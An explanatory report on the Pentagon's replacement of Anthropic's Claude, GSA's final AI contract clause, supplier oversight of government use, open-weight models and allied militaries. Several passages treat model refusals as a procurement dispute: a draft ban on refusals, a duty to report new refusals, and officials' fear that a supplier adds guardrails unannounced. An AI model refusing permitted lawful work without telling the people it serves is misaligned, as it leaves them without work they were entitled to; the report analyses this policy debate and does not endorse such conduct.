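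After companies objected, GSA narrowed the licence it had proposed in March. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of each contract. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA made three changes to the intellectual property terms after June, and that on balance they favour suppliers. None of them restores the March licence, so the final clause probably keeps the narrower one.

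| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of government use | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the contract | Probably the same as in June |
| Conflict with the supplier's commercial terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Foreign models | American systems only | Maximise use of American models | Maximise use of American models, with some exceptions for open ones |
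| Political neutrality | No "ideological dogmas", with diversity policies as the example | Similar principles without that example | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |

Under the narrower licence, an agency that buys a model to summarise benefit claims can't also use it to search location records for suspects. A supplier's usage policy could also still apply wherever it does not conflict with the clause. However, Crowell & Moring do not mention the ban on refusals in their account of the June draft, so it is unclear whether GSA dropped that as well.

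Suppliers still face some pressure over how they train their models. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase whose meaning puzzled Corynne McSherry of EFF, the digital rights group. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final version an improvement but warned that an official could still try to use the wording on accuracy to "force the hand of a vendor".

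The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a policy it can apply before formal rulemaking. The rulemaking will include another round of public comment, but Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found no dates for it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, reported that GSA planned to add the clause to its main purchasing programme on 6 November. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still described this as a plan on 17 November. The clause covers purchasing through GSA, so it does not replace the terms the Pentagon negotiates for its classified networks.

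### Observing use and supplying the next version

Anthropic already could not see what users did with Claude on a classified network. GSA's terms also restrict what suppliers can see on ordinary government systems. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, meaning a supplier's staff could read government data only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the final clause limits where anyone may store or access the data and requires systems that work through several steps to give the government an audit trail. The government will have better records of what the model did, but the supplier may not be allowed to inspect them for misuse.

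The final clause also defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used the model and that reveals the government's methods or non-public activities. Agencies have good reason to protect this information, since a list of searches could expose an investigation. But Microsoft used its own business records to investigate the Israeli military unit's surveillance, and the clause might forbid a supplier from checking on an American agency in the same way, depending on how GSA applies the definition.

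A supplier can still decline to develop or sell another model. In its March draft, GSA asked suppliers only to make a "reasonable effort" to let agencies try a major new version for 30 days, or a minor one for 15, before withdrawing the old version. Agencies would have time to test the replacement but no right to future models.

The final clause gives suppliers seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, increases its bias or worsens its performance. Suppliers would have to report a new refusal only if it counted as worse performance, so the rule only partly addresses the Justice Department's fear that a supplier might add a guardrail without telling anyone. GSA also wants a warning when a model becomes less restricted, which is odd given the Pentagon's complaints.

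### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Early estimates suggested that replacing Anthropic's models would be slow and expensive. On 4 March, CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven as well as change the model. Two weeks later, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the work on Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

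Saunders's comments come from Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), which also reported that users were reluctant to switch. Some delayed the change, and others prepared to go back to Claude if the dispute ended. An official said staff were doing some of Claude's former work by hand, in programs such as Excel. One contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These are a few mostly anonymous opinions from the first weeks, when people were losing a familiar tool and had little experience with the alternatives.

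The department missed its 180-day deadline but, by its own account, finished in just over seven months. Even allowing for doubts about that account, this was much faster than Saunders expected. His estimate may have been too high for a department in a hurry, or officials may have shortened the usual certification.

By September, officials were praising the models that replaced Claude. Michael told reporters that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them", Vincent reported. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the department had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had an interest in presenting the change as a success. Michael was also comparing new versions of ChatGPT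 with a Claude installation that the department was phasing out, so the users' preference may partly reflect the age of the models.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which could not run agents or connect to an email inbox. A better model would not have solved either problem, so the comparison does not show that the substitutes were worse models.

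The department now wants several models on its networks instead of one. Michael's main reason was that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". The policy also weakens each supplier's position, because the department can move work to a competitor when a supplier objects to a use. Using several models costs more, since each needs its own testing and prompts written for one may work badly with another. The Pentagon has to pay for this extra work before a dispute begins, or it will face the same delay again.

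### The bargaining power of an embedded supplier

Anthropic gained time because the military used Claude in Maven and could not stop at once. But that dependence also alarmed Michael and gave him a reason to look for other suppliers.

Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude and never used its strongest bargaining tool, the threat to withdraw support during the war. That threat might have won better terms, or it might have led Hegseth to use the Defense Production Act. It would also have confirmed the officials' worst suspicions. The dispute therefore shows what happens when an embedded supplier cooperates with its own removal, and is a poor guide to what a more aggressive company could achieve.

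Other contractors did little to protect Anthropic's position. According to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, an investor at J2 Ventures said that ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. They had large defence contracts, and for most firms changing a model costs less than losing the Pentagon as a customer. Officials could order the change more easily because these companies and Palantir bore much of the cost of switching.

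### Continued interest in Mythos

Anthropic gained another kind of bargaining power five weeks after the designation, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model was so good at finding software security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Within ten days the Treasury was seeking access and White House officials had met Anthropic to discuss it. The National Security Agency also began using it.

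One person familiar with the matter told the BBC that Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, "throughout the whole period of the controversy", MyJoyOnline reports. Mythos came out in April, so it can't have been in use for the whole period, but the account suggests that the designation did not keep Anthropic's newest model out of the department.

In October, 17 former senior national security officials filed a brief supporting a rehearing, in which they cited the Pentagon's interest in Mythos as an example of what the country loses by excluding Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The government can answer that finding software flaws is different from relying on Claude in combat, and Michael has treated Mythos as a separate matter. But if the department can judge Anthropic's models use by use, it could have kept Claude for some work and excluded it from the rest, although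 Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure was available.

Mythos was valuable because no competitor could match it when it appeared. Britain's AI Security Institute ranked it first in a simulated cyberattack test, ahead of an older Claude model and two from OpenAI. An advantage like that may last only until the next release, but replacing a model in Maven takes months regardless of which supplier has the best one.

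The government also showed that it could control access to a model it wanted. Its June order led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 from every customer, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Relations later improved. Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude, and called him "great". There is no public sign that the government accepted Anthropic's two exceptions in return. It could want Mythos to search for software flaws without changing its position on the exceptions, because that work does not normally involve either of the excluded uses.

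### Models that leave the supplier no say

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor the copies, withdraw them or require its approval for a use. It can attach a licence that prohibits military work, but has little chance of enforcing it on a classified network. An open-weight model therefore gives the Pentagon nearly everything it wanted from Anthropic, if the model is good enough.

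Under GSA's final clause, contractors need not impose the foreign-control requirements on "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Open-weight models are not exempt. The distinction makes sense if the government fears hidden behaviour, because training data offers some evidence of how a model came to behave as it does, and weights alone are hard to interpret. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, had told GSA that some duties were unworkable for open-weight developers. These developers may have no contract with the company selling their model to the government, and may not know about the sale.

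The government could also negotiate for a private copy of a closed model. GSA's June draft expressly let suppliers keep their weights and source code secret, so a purchase on those terms would not include such a copy. Under the final clause, the government owns "custom developments" made specifically for it, while the supplier keeps the underlying model. An agency may own the adjustments a contractor makes to a model for it, but they are of little use without the right to run the original.

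In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to buying rights in AI systems. According to Business Law Today, the department wants to be able to maintain, repair and upgrade these systems with or without the original supplier. It learned the need for this from buying aircraft. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that the Army and Air Force lacked rights to technical data for equipment including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. The lack of rights limited their maintenance plans and could leave them dependent on the manufacturer.

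An all-lawful-use term lets the department use an AI model for any lawful purpose, but not alter it. Suppliers will charge heavily for the right to alter a model, since a leaked copy of the weights could destroy much of a frontier model's commercial value. The department will get the best price if it asks for that right while several companies are still competing for the work.

### France, Britain and China

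In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French AI company, to use its models on infrastructure under French control. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and the military could keep using those even if the company later objected. The agreement's usage terms are not public, so it is unclear whether Mistral kept any restrictions.

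Britain depends more on American companies. In September 2025 its Ministry of Defence agreed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a secure cloud system. Running a system in Britain protects the data, but the June order on Mythos showed that Washington can stop an American company from serving foreigners. A model already installed on an isolated British network could keep working but might receive no updates. Some American allies also use Maven to share intelligence, according to MyJoyOnline, so the Pentagon's choice of models may affect their work.

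A developer keeps little control over a model once it has published the weights. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use and the company called the project unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. A few days later Meta allowed American national security agencies, which would have respected the ban, to use Llama.

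### Whether suppliers will be deterred

Anthropic's supporters predict that its treatment will discourage companies from building safeguards or from selling to the government at all. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology associations warned that companies "will rationally recalculate" whether government business is worth the risk. The former officials wrote in October that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

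So far there is little sign that companies have stopped selling to the military. The Pentagon announced its agreements with replacement suppliers less than two months after designating Anthropic, and the start-ups at J2 Ventures gave up Claude rather than their defence work. But a company that decides not to bid usually leaves no public record, and new AI companies may avoid the military without explaining why.

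The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Google agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks, which fits the forecast. But Google and xAI had accepted all lawful uses on GenAI.mil before Hegseth threatened anyone, so they may have wanted the business on those terms anyway. OpenAI obtained stricter wording on surveillance three days after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. Companies that objected together during the public consultations also persuaded GSA to narrow its licence. Anthropic, negotiating alone with a department about to go to war, had much less success.

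Pentagon officials expect the opposite, a dependable supply from companies willing to support every lawful mission. The speed of the replacement and the number of new suppliers support that expectation. But by early December the department had relied on the new suppliers alone for only about two months, if its October statement was accurate, and it has not published how often the substitutes refuse or fail.

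Companies also change their positions, as Google has on military AI. Google could reverse its position again, which would test whether the department's policy of using several models works.
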